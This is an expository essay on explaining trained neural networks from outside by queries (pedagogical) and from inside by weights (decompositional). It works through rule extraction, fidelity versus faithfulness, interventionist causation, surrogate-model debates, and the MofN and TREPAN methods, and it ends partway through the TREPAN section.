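# Pedagogical and Decompositional Explanation of Neural Networks: Explaining a Model from Outside or Inside

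## Two ways to explain a trained network

A neural network is a computer model made of simple units joined by weighted connections. Its designers choose how to arrange the units, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, and people can rarely find it by reading the weights. Explaining a trained network means stating, in a form people can follow, what its outputs depend on or how it computes them.

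Researchers explain a trained network from inside or from outside. To produce a *decompositional* explanation, they analyse the network's weights and units and combine the results into an account of the whole. This requires internal access (also called white-box access), the ability to read a model's weights, activations or gradients. To produce a *pedagogical* explanation, they choose inputs, record the network's outputs and learn an explanation from those records alone. They then treat the network as a black box, a model known only through its inputs and outputs, whether or not its internals are available. A query is an input that the explainer chooses, together with the network's output on it.

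Outside methods need far less access to the network than inside methods do, and for many commercial systems they are the only methods available to anyone but the owner. The dispute is over whether they provide true explanations of how inputs cause outputs or just good imitations of the network.

### What there is to explain

The early work on both approaches dealt mostly with feed-forward networks, in which activity passes in one direction through layers of units. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, sets out how they compute. Input units hold the values of the features, such as a patient's age or one letter of a DNA sequence. Every later unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias:

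net input = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + bias

A transfer function then turns the net input into the unit's activation. The function may be a threshold (1 if the net input exceeds 0, otherwise 0) or a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the outputs, allow the network to respond to combinations of features. Finally, a decision procedure converts the output activations into an answer, for instance the class whose output unit is most active.

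An explanation of a trained network may address a single output, such as why an applicant was refused. It may also address the whole input-output function, which determines the output for every possible input, or the mechanism, the internal steps by which the network turns an input into an output. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) observe in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* that developers usually need to understand a system's basic processes to debug it, while owners, users and the people whose data it handles more often ask how a particular outcome came about.

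### The 1995 taxonomy

The names for the two approaches come from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). The methods it surveyed were all meant to turn a trained network into symbolic rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the class is C". *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) summarises the survey's three categories. Decompositional algorithms extract rules from each unit and then aggregate them. Pedagogical algorithms treat the network as opaque and look for rules that map inputs directly to outputs. Eclectic algorithms mix the two, for example by using the weights to guide a learning algorithm that otherwise works from the network's outputs.

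Craven's thesis illustrates the decompositional procedure with a network that has five inputs, three hidden units and one output. Analysing each hidden unit separately gives three rules: h₁ is on when x₁ and x₂ are on; h₂ is on when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are on; h₃ is on when x₅ is on. Analysing the output unit gives a fourth rule, that y is on when any hidden unit is on. Substituting the first three rules into the fourth removes the hidden units and leaves a description of y in terms of the inputs. The procedure assumes that each unit is approximately either on or off. Craven points out that hidden units in trained networks often use intermediate activations, and that a meaningful feature may be spread across many units, so that rules for single units mean little.

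These categories differ in what the survey calls *translucency*, the degree to which a method examines the network's internals. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) lists the other criteria as the language of the rules, their quality, the computation needed to extract them, and the portability of the method across network architectures. According to Zhou, quality had four parts: fidelity to the network, accuracy on the task, consistency between training sessions, and comprehensibility, which researchers measured by counting rules and conditions.

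Later authors disagree about who deserves the credit. *Eclectic Extraction* attributes the label "decompositional" to Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, while Ras and colleagues say that Craven and Shavlik introduced the pedagogical approach and that Andrews and colleagues named it. Texts from the 1990s mostly support Ras and colleagues on the naming. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) date the "ADT taxonomy", evidently named from the initials of three surnames, to 1995. Craven's 1996 thesis sorts earlier methods under different terms, "local" and "global". However, Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, describes the taxonomy as an extension of Craven and Shavlik's 1994 paper, so that paper may have suggested part of the classification.

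The idea of testing a network from outside is a little older than either the name or the paper. Craven describes a method that Saito and Nakano published in 1988. To test a candidate rule, they switched on the inputs that the rule required to be on, left the rest off, and checked whether the network gave the rule's class. Then they also switched on the inputs that the rule required to be off. They accepted the rule if the network gave the class in the first case but not in the second. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) added the idea of treating extraction as a learning problem. A learning algorithm tries to learn the function that the network computes, using examples that the network labels. The network is in effect the teacher, which is presumably why the approach was named "pedagogical".

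### One network, explained twice

Craven's thesis also has a network small enough to explain completely by both routes. It is a perceptron, a network with no hidden units. It has five inputs, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. The output is 1 when the weighted sum plus the bias exceeds 0, or in other words when

6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ > 9

Start from inside, with the weights. The weight on x₄ is 0, so x₄ never matters. Without x₁ the sum can reach at most 4 + 4 = 8, which falls short of 9, so x₁ has to be on. With x₁ on, the other inputs must contribute more than 3. If x₅ is off, either x₂ or x₃ will do, since each contributes 4. If x₅ is on it takes away 4, and then only x₂ and x₃ together are enough. That gives three rules for an output of 1:

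- x₁ on, x₂ on, x₃ on
- x₁ on, x₂ on, x₅ off
- x₁ on, x₃ on, x₅ off

Craven checks that the middle rule is valid and as general as it can be. The rule's conditions fix the total, bias included, at 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. The inputs that the rule leaves open, x₃ and x₄, can add anything from 0 to 4, so the total stays between 1 and 5 and the output is always 1. (The thesis prints 6 in place of 4 here, which must be a slip because its next calculation has the correct maximum of 5.) Without the condition that x₅ is off, the total can fall to −3, and the rule fails for some inputs.

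Now suppose someone doesn't know the weights and can only submit inputs. Five on-off inputs allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, few enough to try them all. The 16 with x₁ off all give 0, and the 16 with x₁ on give the following outputs.

| x₂ | x₃ | x₅ | Output with x₄ off | Output with x₄ on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
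| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are identical, so x₄ makes no difference. Four rows have output 1, and pairing those that differ in a single input gives the rules. The rows 1-0-0 and 1-1-0 differ only in x₃, so x₃ is irrelevant when x₂ is on and x₅ is off, which is the middle rule above. Pairing 0-1-0 with 1-1-0 gives the rule with x₃ on and x₅ off, and pairing 1-1-0 with 1-1-1 gives the rule with x₂ and x₃ on. These rules can't be merged further, and they are the same three rules derived from the weights.

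Working from the weights took only a few lines of arithmetic. Exhaustive querying takes twice as many queries with each extra input, so 30 on-off inputs would need more than a billion, and continuous inputs can't be listed completely. Practical pedagogical methods therefore work from a sample, and their results are only as good as the sample and the method of generalising from it. The weights also show how near each input comes to the threshold. This information is missing from the 32 answers, and doubling all the weights and the bias would leave those answers unchanged.

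### Where the labels blur

Craven's "local" and "global" look like the same distinction under other names, but they are not quite. Local methods break the network into single-layer pieces and describe each unit, which is close enough to decompositional. Global methods produce rules that connect inputs to outputs directly, and nothing in that definition forbids looking at the weights. One of Craven's global methods, by Tchoumatchenko and Ganascia, decides whether an input counts for or against a class by following the signs of the weights along each path through the network. It is global in its results and works entirely from inside. ("Local" has since acquired another sense. Ras and colleagues use it, as most recent authors do, for an explanation of one output.)

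Validity interval analysis is the hardest method to classify as pedagogical or decompositional. Thrun developed it in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* to prove rules about a network. To prove that every input in a certain region belongs to class C, Thrun gives each unit an interval within which its activation must lie. The region sets the intervals of the input units, while the output unit is given an interval that would put the input outside C. Linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values a sum can take under given constraints, then narrows the intervals layer by layer, forwards and backwards through the weights. If the constraints contradict each other, no input in the region can fall outside C, so the rule holds for the whole region, including the infinitely many inputs that nobody has tried.

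The backward pass lets Thrun's method prove some rules that a forward pass alone cannot. Suppose one hidden unit has activation x and another 1 − x, with x anywhere from 0 to 1, and the output is their sum, which is always 1. An earlier method of Gallant's, which only passes intervals forward, treats the hidden units as independent. It therefore gives the output a range of 0 to 2 and cannot confirm that the output exceeds 0.4. Thrun's method starts by assuming that the output is at most 0.4. Each hidden unit must then be at most 0.4 as well, so x must be both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. This contradiction proves that the output exceeds 0.4. Thrun's method still handles the layers one at a time, though, and can miss true rules.

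Thrun tested the method on a network that modelled a robot arm, to find which joint angles kept the arm's tip clear of the table. Under one rule, a position was safe whenever the second joint was at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3, regardless of the other joints. This rule covered 17.1 per cent of all configurations. The rules became narrow near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, and 10,000 of them covered 84.4 per cent of the space.

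Zhou classifies validity interval analysis as pedagogical, Craven calls it global, and Corbett-Clark puts it in a separate class, "functional". Each classification is defensible. Thrun stresses that the method analyses the input-output relation of the network as a whole, and Duch, in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, explains translucency as a contrast between analysing individual nodes and analysing the total network function. On that reading, the method belongs at the pedagogical end. But it is not a black-box method, because it needs the network's weights.

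Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method has also been classified in different ways. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) lists it as black-box, while Zhou lists it as eclectic. Corbett-Clark's description suggests a reason. The method learns from examples labelled by the network, but it also needs a procedure to check each proposed rule, and one option is Thrun's, which reads the network's weights. (TREPAN, the decision-tree method that Craven and Shavlik developed next, relies on queries.) The 1994 method is also hard to classify in modern terms. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, equate "pedagogical" with "model-agnostic", the usual term for methods such as LIME and SHAP that can work on any model, but a method that needs a network's weights is not model-agnostic.

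The labels "pedagogical" and "decompositional" conflate what an explanation describes with the evidence that supports it. Validity interval analysis describes the network's input-output function using evidence from inside the network. A strictly pedagogical explanation may describe the same function, but its only evidence is how the network responds to queries.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Researchers usually grade extracted rules by their fidelity, the share of tested inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output. In Zhou's notation, with f_R for the function that the rules compute, f_N for the network's and X for the test set,

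fidelity = 1 − Prob{x ∈ X : f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)}

Accuracy is measured the same way, but against the correct answer instead of the network's. Fidelity and accuracy conflict when the network makes a mistake, because a rule that copies the mistake gains fidelity and loses accuracy. Zhou concludes that anyone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy, since rules that correct its errors misdescribe it.

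High fidelity is weaker evidence than it looks. Craven's perceptron outputs 0 on 24 of its 32 possible inputs, so the explanation that it always outputs 0 has a fidelity of 75 per cent. The choice of test set matters even more. Suppose that x₂ and x₃ are equal in every test case. Then the rule "the output is 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ are on" has perfect fidelity, and so does the same rule with x₃ in place of x₂. The two rules differ on whether x₂ or x₃ matters, and both are false, since each is wrong on four of the 32 possible inputs.

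Faithfulness is the stronger property of being true of the network, and it has two forms. An explanation is faithful to input-output relations if it correctly describes how the output would change when an input changes in a stated way, including changes not in the test set. It is faithful to the mechanism if it correctly describes the internal steps. Much of the literature does not distinguish these properties. Ras and colleagues define fidelity as agreement with the input-output mapping and call a method with such agreement "faithful", and Zhou treats rules that replicate a network's behaviour as the way to understand its "working mechanism".

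Rules can match a network's behaviour perfectly without describing its mechanism. Suppose a second network has three hidden units, one for each of the perceptron's three rules, and an output unit that turns on when any of them is on. It gives the same output as the perceptron on all 32 inputs, so no one could tell from the outputs alone which network produced them. The three rules are faithful to the input-output relations of both networks, but they describe the mechanism of only the second, which checks three separate conditions. The perceptron adds up weights once and compares the total with a threshold.

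## Why changing inputs reveals what a network responds to

The case for explaining a network from outside rests on a theory of causation. In the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, apply this account to models that outsiders can only query. In their version, X helps explain Y if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on X changes the probability distribution of Y.

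Interventions can show which of two related facts explains the other. Shortening a flagpole shortens its shadow, but shining a lamp on the shadow leaves the pole unchanged, so the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the other way round. Sani and colleagues recall that this is a well-known difficulty for an older view, on which explaining a fact means deriving it from laws and circumstances. Given the sun's position, one can derive the shadow's length from the pole's height or the height from the shadow's length, so derivation alone doesn't show which explains which.

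An intervention on X must leave alone everything else that affects Y, except what changes because of X. Medical researchers assign treatments at random because they can't hold everything else about a patient fixed. With a trained network the explainer can. Whoever submits a query sets every input, and the weights stay the same from one query to the next. Two queries that differ in a single input are therefore a controlled experiment on the network itself, and if the outputs differ, that input made the difference. (Some models choose their outputs partly at random, as language models usually do. The explainer then has to repeat each query and compare how often each output occurs.)

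### Six queries to a perceptron

For example, we can give the five-input perceptron from the previous section the input (1,1,0,0,0), where only x₁ and x₂ are on, and then change one input at a time. The explainer has access to only the last column. The weighted sums, which must exceed 9 for the perceptron to activate, let the reader check the outputs.

| Change to (1,1,0,0,0) | Weighted sum | Output |
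|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 1 |
| x₁ off | 4 | 0 |
| x₂ off | 6 | 0 |
| x₃ on | 14 | 1 |
| x₄ on | 10 | 1 |
| x₅ on | 6 | 0 |

At this input, then, the output depends on x₁, x₂ and x₅, but not on x₃ or x₄. This result holds only for this input. The six queries don't show that x₃ would matter if x₂ were off, but that x₄ never matters.

For a statement about the network in general, one can average over the other inputs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x, and the average causal effect of switching X on is

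E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

where E is the expected value of the output. If each of the other inputs is on half the time, independently, the effect is 0.5 for x₁, 0.25 for x₂ and for x₃, −0.25 for x₅ and 0 for x₄. A different mix of inputs would give different averages, so an average effect always belongs to a network together with a population of inputs.

An explainer that has only records of past cases can't separate the effects of x₂ and x₄ if the two coincide in every record, however many records there are. If the other inputs are evenly mixed, the output is 1 in three-eighths of the records with x₄ on and in one-eighth of those with x₄ off. The difference, 0.25, is the same for x₂, because x₂ and x₄ are on in the same records.

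The records contain (1,0,0,0,0), with output 0, and (1,1,0,1,0), with output 1. Both x₂ and x₄ differ between them, so they don't show which input changed the output. The explainer therefore submits (1,1,0,0,0), where x₂ is on without x₄, and the output is 1. Switching on x₂ is enough to change the output, and also switching on x₄ makes no difference. But x₄ could still be enough by itself, as in a network that outputs 1 when either input is on. A further query, (1,0,0,1,0), gives 0, which rules that out for this setting of the other inputs.

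### When more than one cause is enough

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter when an output has more causes than it needs. At (1,1,1,0,0) the perceptron's weighted sum is 14. Switching off x₂ lowers it to 10, which still exceeds the threshold of 9. Switching off x₃ or switching on x₅ has the same effect. Any two of these three changes together lower the sum to 6 and the output to 0, yet judged by single changes, only x₁ matters here.

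Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of *actual causation*, the causation of one particular outcome, deals with such cases. Roughly, a fact is an actual cause if the outcome would depend on it once certain other variables were held at suitable values. Their 2005 version lets those values differ from the real ones, provided that the outcome persists while the candidate cause is in place. If x₃ is held at 0, the output depends on x₂, so x₂ being on is a cause of the output at (1,1,1,0,0). x₃ being on and x₅ being off are also causes, by the same reasoning. Halpern's 2015 revision allows other variables to be held only at their real values. For this network, a cause is then a minimal set of inputs whose joint change alters the output: x₁ alone, or any two of x₂, x₃ and x₅.

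The two versions differ on whether x₂ is a cause or only part of one, but under both, x₄ is neither. Querying the network is enough to apply either version, because both depend only on what the output would be for specified combinations of inputs.

### Five conditions

Querying a network on two inputs establishes how it responds to those two inputs. Explanations usually claim more, either about a whole class of inputs or in terms of features that nobody can set directly, and these broader claims hold only under certain conditions.

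1. The explainer can choose the inputs. Someone limited to past records has the problem of x₂ and x₄, and can escape it only with further assumptions. Sani and colleagues work from records in this way. Their method looks for patterns of independence, such as a feature that stops being associated with the output once others are taken into account, and infers which causal graphs could have produced them. It has to assume that every independence in the data reflects a missing causal link and isn't a coincidence. They note that simulated interventions, where possible, may be more informative.

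2. The variables that the explainer changes are the ones that the explanation names. In image classification they often aren't. A person wants to hear about a curved beak or fluid in the lung, while the network's inputs are pixels. Changing one background pixel usually does nothing, and changing the whole background or the lighting may change the label. Named features bring back confounding, too. In one of Sani and colleagues' graphs, a disease produces several findings on an X-ray, the findings produce the pixels, and the network computes its output from the pixels. A finding that has no effect on the output can still be correlated with it, because it shares a cause with a finding that does.

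3. The inputs tried cover the cases claimed. An explainer who always leaves x₅ off will conclude that the perceptron's output is 1 exactly when x₁ is on together with x₂ or x₃. This is right for all 16 inputs with x₅ off and wrong for 4 of the 16 with x₅ on.

4. There are enough queries. With 30 on-off inputs, changing each one once takes 31 queries, including the original. Changing every pair takes another 435, and there may be effects that need three changes at once. Random sampling is cheaper but gives a weaker guarantee. If an explanation correctly predicts the output for 300 randomly drawn inputs, one can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs from the same source. The inputs that someone cares about may be in that 1 per cent, or may come from another source altogether.

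5. The claim is about inputs and outputs, not mechanism. No query could tell the perceptron from the network with three hidden units that matches all its outputs.

None of these conditions requires the explainer to know the weights, but they don't always hold. A bank customer with one refusal letter can't choose the inputs, and even an auditor with unlimited queries may find it hard to change one feature of a text or an image without changing another.

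### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Changing the inputs tests the network itself, so the results describe how the network behaves. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, distinguishes how an explanation represents the model from how the model represents the phenomenon it predicts, two questions that are easy to confuse. Querying the network provides evidence only about the first question.

Suppose a lender's model takes age as an input, and an applicant's score rises when we raise their age by ten years and hold the other inputs fixed. This shows that the age input affects the score, but not that older people repay more reliably. Nor does it show that this applicant's score would rise by the same amount over the next ten years, since their income and credit history would change too.

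A model can depend on a variable that has no statistical relation to the outcome. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe these "suppressor variables" in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. In their example, age doesn't predict loan default, but it does affect other variables that predict default, and the model uses age to subtract that effect. Explanation methods mark age as important. This is correct about the model, because changing the age input changes the prediction, and an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses age needs that information. Afroogh and colleagues regard the result as misleading, and it is misleading if a reader takes it as a fact about borrowers.

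Afroogh and colleagues also argue that causal claims are about interventions, and that correlations between features and outputs are at best hints of causation. They add that causal methods need strong assumptions, for example about confounders. Most of these assumptions are unnecessary when the explainer can set the inputs named in the explanation, but they are needed again to extend the result from the network to patients or borrowers.

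### Must a simpler model be wrong?

Many outside explanations consist of a surrogate model, a simpler model that researchers fit to imitate the network's outputs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to all such explanations, arguing that a completely faithful surrogate would equal the network, so nobody would need the network. On this argument, any surrogate worth having must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent, and a user who can't tell when has no reason to trust it.

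Close agreement isn't enough for Rudin either, because a surrogate may use different features from the original model. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin discusses, so a surrogate could use race and still predict the model's outputs fairly well. This possibility is central to the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Afroogh and colleagues restate the dilemma that once a second model is completely faithful, the original is no longer a black box and needs no explaining. They add that surrogates tend to be least accurate near the boundary between two outputs, where the cases are least obvious and an explanation would be most useful.

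This argument does not prove that explanations must be wrong. The three rules for the perceptron are right on all 32 inputs without copying its weights. Rudin's answer to such cases is that the original model was interpretable all along. But this changes the conclusion from the claim that a true explanation is impossible to the claim that a complete and true one could replace the model. That is often good advice about which model to use. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, agrees that an interpretable model is preferable when it predicts equally well, and cites evidence that this is often possible for tabular data. Räz points out that when the interpretable model predicts less well, some of what the original model correctly captured about the phenomenon is also lost.

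The argument also doesn't apply to many outside explanations. For example, "At (1,1,0,0,0), switching off x₂ changes the output to 0" is a true statement about the network, not a surrogate that approximates it.

Most surrogates for large networks are wrong in places. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends them by comparing them to idealised models in science. Those models provide understanding even though they misrepresent their targets, so a surrogate doesn't need perfect fidelity or an algorithm similar to the network's. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, similarly compares surrogates to a subway map, which distorts distances but has to get the lines, stations and intersections right. Páez says a good model is "true enough" for its purpose, a phrase taken from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

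Sullivan follows the philosopher Michael Strevens in holding that an idealisation is harmless if it distorts only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law treats the particles of a gas as if they didn't interact. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related, so the false assumption is harmless and even shows what is irrelevant. At high pressure the interactions matter, and physicists use another law. Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which simplified computation by assuming that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the simplification was later dropped.

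The same test works on the perceptron. A surrogate can leave out x₄ without any loss. The rule "x₁ together with x₂ or x₃" also leaves out x₅, and it agrees with the network on 28 of the 32 inputs, or 87.5 per cent, close to Rudin's figure. The rule is a reasonable simplification for someone who knows that it only holds with x₅ off and whose cases are all like that, but it gives a false answer to anyone asking whether x₅ matters. Rudin is also right that agreement with the network isn't enough, since a surrogate may use x₄ in place of x₂ on inputs where the two have the same value. An explainer who can submit new inputs can detect this error by giving x₂ and x₄ different values.

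A general defence of idealisation doesn't justify the methods in use. Sullivan accepts that falsehood in itself isn't the problem, but concludes that the leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods often fail as idealisations. Páez requires a surrogate model to be close to the original and its limits to be disclosed. Räz asks that people at least label idealisations as such, though later work often drops the label.

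Beyond some point, an explanation can become more accurate only by becoming less simple. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, describe approximation as one way to make an incomprehensible explanation comprehensible. A decision tree can approximate a neural network as closely as one likes, given enough branches. In practice, the trees for useful networks grow very large as they become more accurate, until they no longer help people understand the network. Rudin's dilemma therefore remains as a practical trade-off, and someone has to decide which differences the explanation may ignore, based on how it will be used.

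Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, considers explanations used to judge whether a decision was justified. People assess the decisions of judges and councils from short statements of what the decision-maker believed and wanted, without examining anyone's brain. Zerilli argues that a similarly brief account of a model is often enough, even if highly idealised, as long as it reliably predicts what the model does. For example, if a risk tool rates offenders as high-risk only when they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8, one can predict that it won't rate an 18-year-old with an offence score of 7 as high-risk. One can also debate whether age and offence score are proper grounds for the rating.

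Zerilli's argument works for that purpose only if "reliably predicts" covers altered inputs. Otherwise Rudin's surrogate that cites race would pass, and the person affected would challenge a reason the model never used. Zerilli does ask for accurate predictions on inputs that may be new to the system, but those inputs must also separate features that usually occur together. The argument doesn't extend to repairing or improving the model, which is a different purpose.

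### Explanation without mechanism

Another objection would apply even if an explanation were right about every input. Mechanist philosophers hold that explaining something means showing how its parts and their activities produce it. Erasmus and colleagues summarise this standard as an account without gaps or missing parts. A list of which inputs change the output leaves out everything that happens between input and output, so by this standard it is at best incomplete.

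However, mechanists can't easily deny that such a list states causes. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, notes that Carl Craver's mechanistic account builds on Woodward's, and that the "activities" in a mechanism are causes in the interventionist sense. The dispute is about whether causes at the level of inputs and outputs can explain anything without the steps in between.

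Yao's reply is pluralism, the view that there are several kinds of explanation and none replaces the others. Relevance depends on the contrast someone asks about. Someone can explain what a computer program does without describing the electrons in the processor, even though their movement runs the program. Describing the electrons would make it harder to see the regularities that hold at the level of the program. Similarly, a description of the internal process behind one output need not replace a rule about how a model treats patterns of input features.

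Pluralism is sometimes too permissive, since it could accept anything that someone calls an explanation. Räz hopes for a reasonably clear account of why each kind of explanation explains. The interventionist theory provides one for outside explanations, which explain by showing what would have changed the output. An applicant who asks why the model refused a loan rather than granting it wants to know this, and a list of weights wouldn't answer the question in any usable form. An engineer who asks how the network arrives at the refusal is asking about the mechanism, which a list of inputs doesn't explain, even if we accept pluralism.

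Erasmus and colleagues argue that neural networks, however complex, are already explainable on four standard philosophical accounts, including the mechanistic one. On that account, the nodes and layers are the parts, and signalling is the activity. Erasmus and colleagues also count a coarse description of inputs and outputs as a mechanism at a high level of abstraction, which stretches the word, since such a description has no working parts. Their more useful point is that a complete account of a large network from inside would be too complicated to understand. Anyone who shortens it has to decide which omissions are harmless, just as someone who builds a surrogate from outside does.

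Internal evidence may still help with questions about inputs and outputs. Räz observes that people who only want to know how a prediction came about may learn things from the model's structure or training that a black-box method couldn't show them. Páez, who defends surrogates, argues that people who merely experiment with inputs can form only generalisations "with a very weak inductive base", and that genuine counterfactual reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works.

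Páez's demand is too strict when the input is fully specified. Climate scientists need a theory to say what would happen if all human activity ceased, because they can't run the Earth again. But a network can be run again, so we can find its output for a given input by querying it. His objection still holds for every input that nobody has submitted. Thrun's interval method can sometimes cover such inputs, but it requires the weights. An explainer who can only query the network, and can't try every possible input, must assume that it responds to the untried inputs as it did to the sample.

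## DNA and pronunciation networks explained from inside and outside

The five-input perceptron was small enough for both approaches to find the same set of exact rules. On larger networks, both usually have to approximate. Craven's thesis tests which approximates better by applying an inside method, MofN-sws, and an outside method, TREPAN, to the same trained networks.

The networks performed two tasks. The first was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene. Each of the 468 examples was a sequence of 57 bases from the bacterium *E. coli*. The second task came from NETtalk, a project that trained networks to pronounce English. Craven used a reduced version, in which the network took seven letters of text as input and predicted the stress of the middle letter but not its sound. This version had five stress classes and 5,438 examples, drawn from the 1,000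 most common English words. All the networks had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 20 units.

### MofN: rules from clustered weights

An m-of-n rule holds when at least m of its n conditions hold. "At least 2 of x₃, x₄ and x₅", for example, replaces three ordinary rules, one for each pair. Towell and Shavlik designed the MofN algorithm in 1993 to find such rules in a network's weights. It has six steps:

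1. Cluster: for each hidden and output unit, group incoming weights of similar size. The algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are closer than a chosen distance.
2. Average: give every weight in a group the group's average size.
3. Eliminate: treat the unit as an on-off switch, and delete groups that can't affect whether it turns on, or that never do so on the training examples.
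4. Optimise: retrain the biases to compensate for these changes.
5. Extract: write each unit as a rule that holds when a weighted sum of conditions exceeds a threshold.
6. Simplify: remove the weights and thresholds, and restate the rule in m-of-n form.

The thesis illustrates the method with a unit that has five inputs. After averaging, the weights are 7.1, 7.1, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5, and the bias is −4.5, so the unit turns on when the weighted sum exceeds 4.5. Either of the first two inputs is enough, but it takes two of the last three. This gives two rules: the unit turns on if at least 1 of x₁ and x₂ is on, or if at least 2 of x₃, x₄ and x₅ are on.

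These rules are exact for the averaged weights, but averaging can change what a unit does. The earlier perceptron has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. With a clustering distance of 3, the weights 6, 4, 4 and −4 form one cluster, and each becomes 4.5 in size. Suppose that retraining then moves the bias to −7. The unit now follows a single rule, which gives 1 when at least 3 of "x₁ on", "x₂ on", "x₃ on" and "x₅ off" are true. This rule is shorter than the three original rules and agrees with the original perceptron on 30 of the 32 inputs. It disagrees on the two inputs where x₂ and x₃ are on and x₁ and x₅ are off. The rule gives 1 for these, but the original perceptron gives 0 because it never outputs 1 when x₁ is off.

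MofN therefore works best when the weights already form tight clusters. Towell and Shavlik built it for knowledge-based networks, whose starting weights encode hand-written rules. Connections that the rules mention start at about 4 or −4, and the rest start close to 0. Towell reported that MofN didn't find small, accurate rule sets in ordinary networks.

Craven's version, MofN-sws, addresses this by changing how the network is trained. The last three letters stand for soft weight-sharing, a technique that Nowlan and Hinton published in 1992. Ordinary training minimises the error E on the training examples. Soft weight-sharing minimises

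C = λE − Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a weight, pⱼ(wᵢ) is the height of the j-th of several bell curves at that weight, πⱼ is that curve's share of the mixture, and λ sets how much errors count. The second term penalises weights that are far from the centre of every curve, so training pulls the weights towards a few common values and also adjusts the curves. Craven gave each unit its own five curves because MofN clusters each unit's weights separately.

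Someone who receives a finished network can't retrain it this way without replacing the network they wanted to explain. The special training mattered less than expected. When Craven ran the same extraction on ordinarily trained NETtalk networks, the rules were as accurate (83.1 per cent against 83.0) but contained about 108 more conditions. On promoters, soft weight-sharing made essentially no difference.

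### TREPAN: a tree grown from queries

TREPAN, short for "trees parroting networks", produces a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a class. It uses the network as an oracle, which means it can submit any input and get the network's answer. It doesn't need to see the network's weights or have the network trained in a special way, so it can also explain other classifiers, or several networks that vote.

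TREPAN replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers, then builds the tree from the top down. An ordinary tree learner has less data at each level, because each test divides the examples among its branches. TREPAN makes up for this by querying the network for labels on more inputs. In these experiments, it collected at least 10,000 labelled inputs at a node before choosing a test or a class there.

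New inputs must satisfy every test on the path to the node. For example, if the path requires x₁ to be on and at least one of x₂ and x₃ to be on, TREPAN generates only inputs that meet both requirements. Within these constraints, it draws each feature's value separately, using the frequencies in the training data. For continuous features, it uses a smoothed version of those frequencies. It can re-estimate the frequencies at lower nodes, which captures some, but not all, of the dependence between features.

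TREPAN grows the tree one node at a time, starting with the node N that has the highest value of

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

where reach(N) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that receives 40 per cent of inputs at 90 per cent fidelity scores 0.04. One that receives only 10 per cent but has 50 per cent fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

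The tests are m-of-n expressions, as in MofN, but TREPAN finds them by search. It starts with the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then tries adding others, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. It keeps the two best candidates at each stage and rejects an addition that doesn't significantly change how the test divides the inputs. Two such tests can represent the perceptron exactly. The first checks whether x₁ is on, and the second checks whether at least 2 of "x₂ on", "x₃ on" and "x₅ off" hold.

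A node becomes a leaf, with no further tests, when the network has given the same answer to enough inputs there. The number required is

z²(1 − ε)/ε

where ε is the tolerated share of exceptions and z depends on the confidence wanted. To be 95 per cent confident that exceptions make up less than 5 per cent, TREPAN needs 52 identical answers and no others. A limit on the whole tree, 31 tests in the thesis, keeps it readable. From the series of trees grown up to that limit, TREPAN returns the one with the highest fidelity on examples set aside for the purpose.

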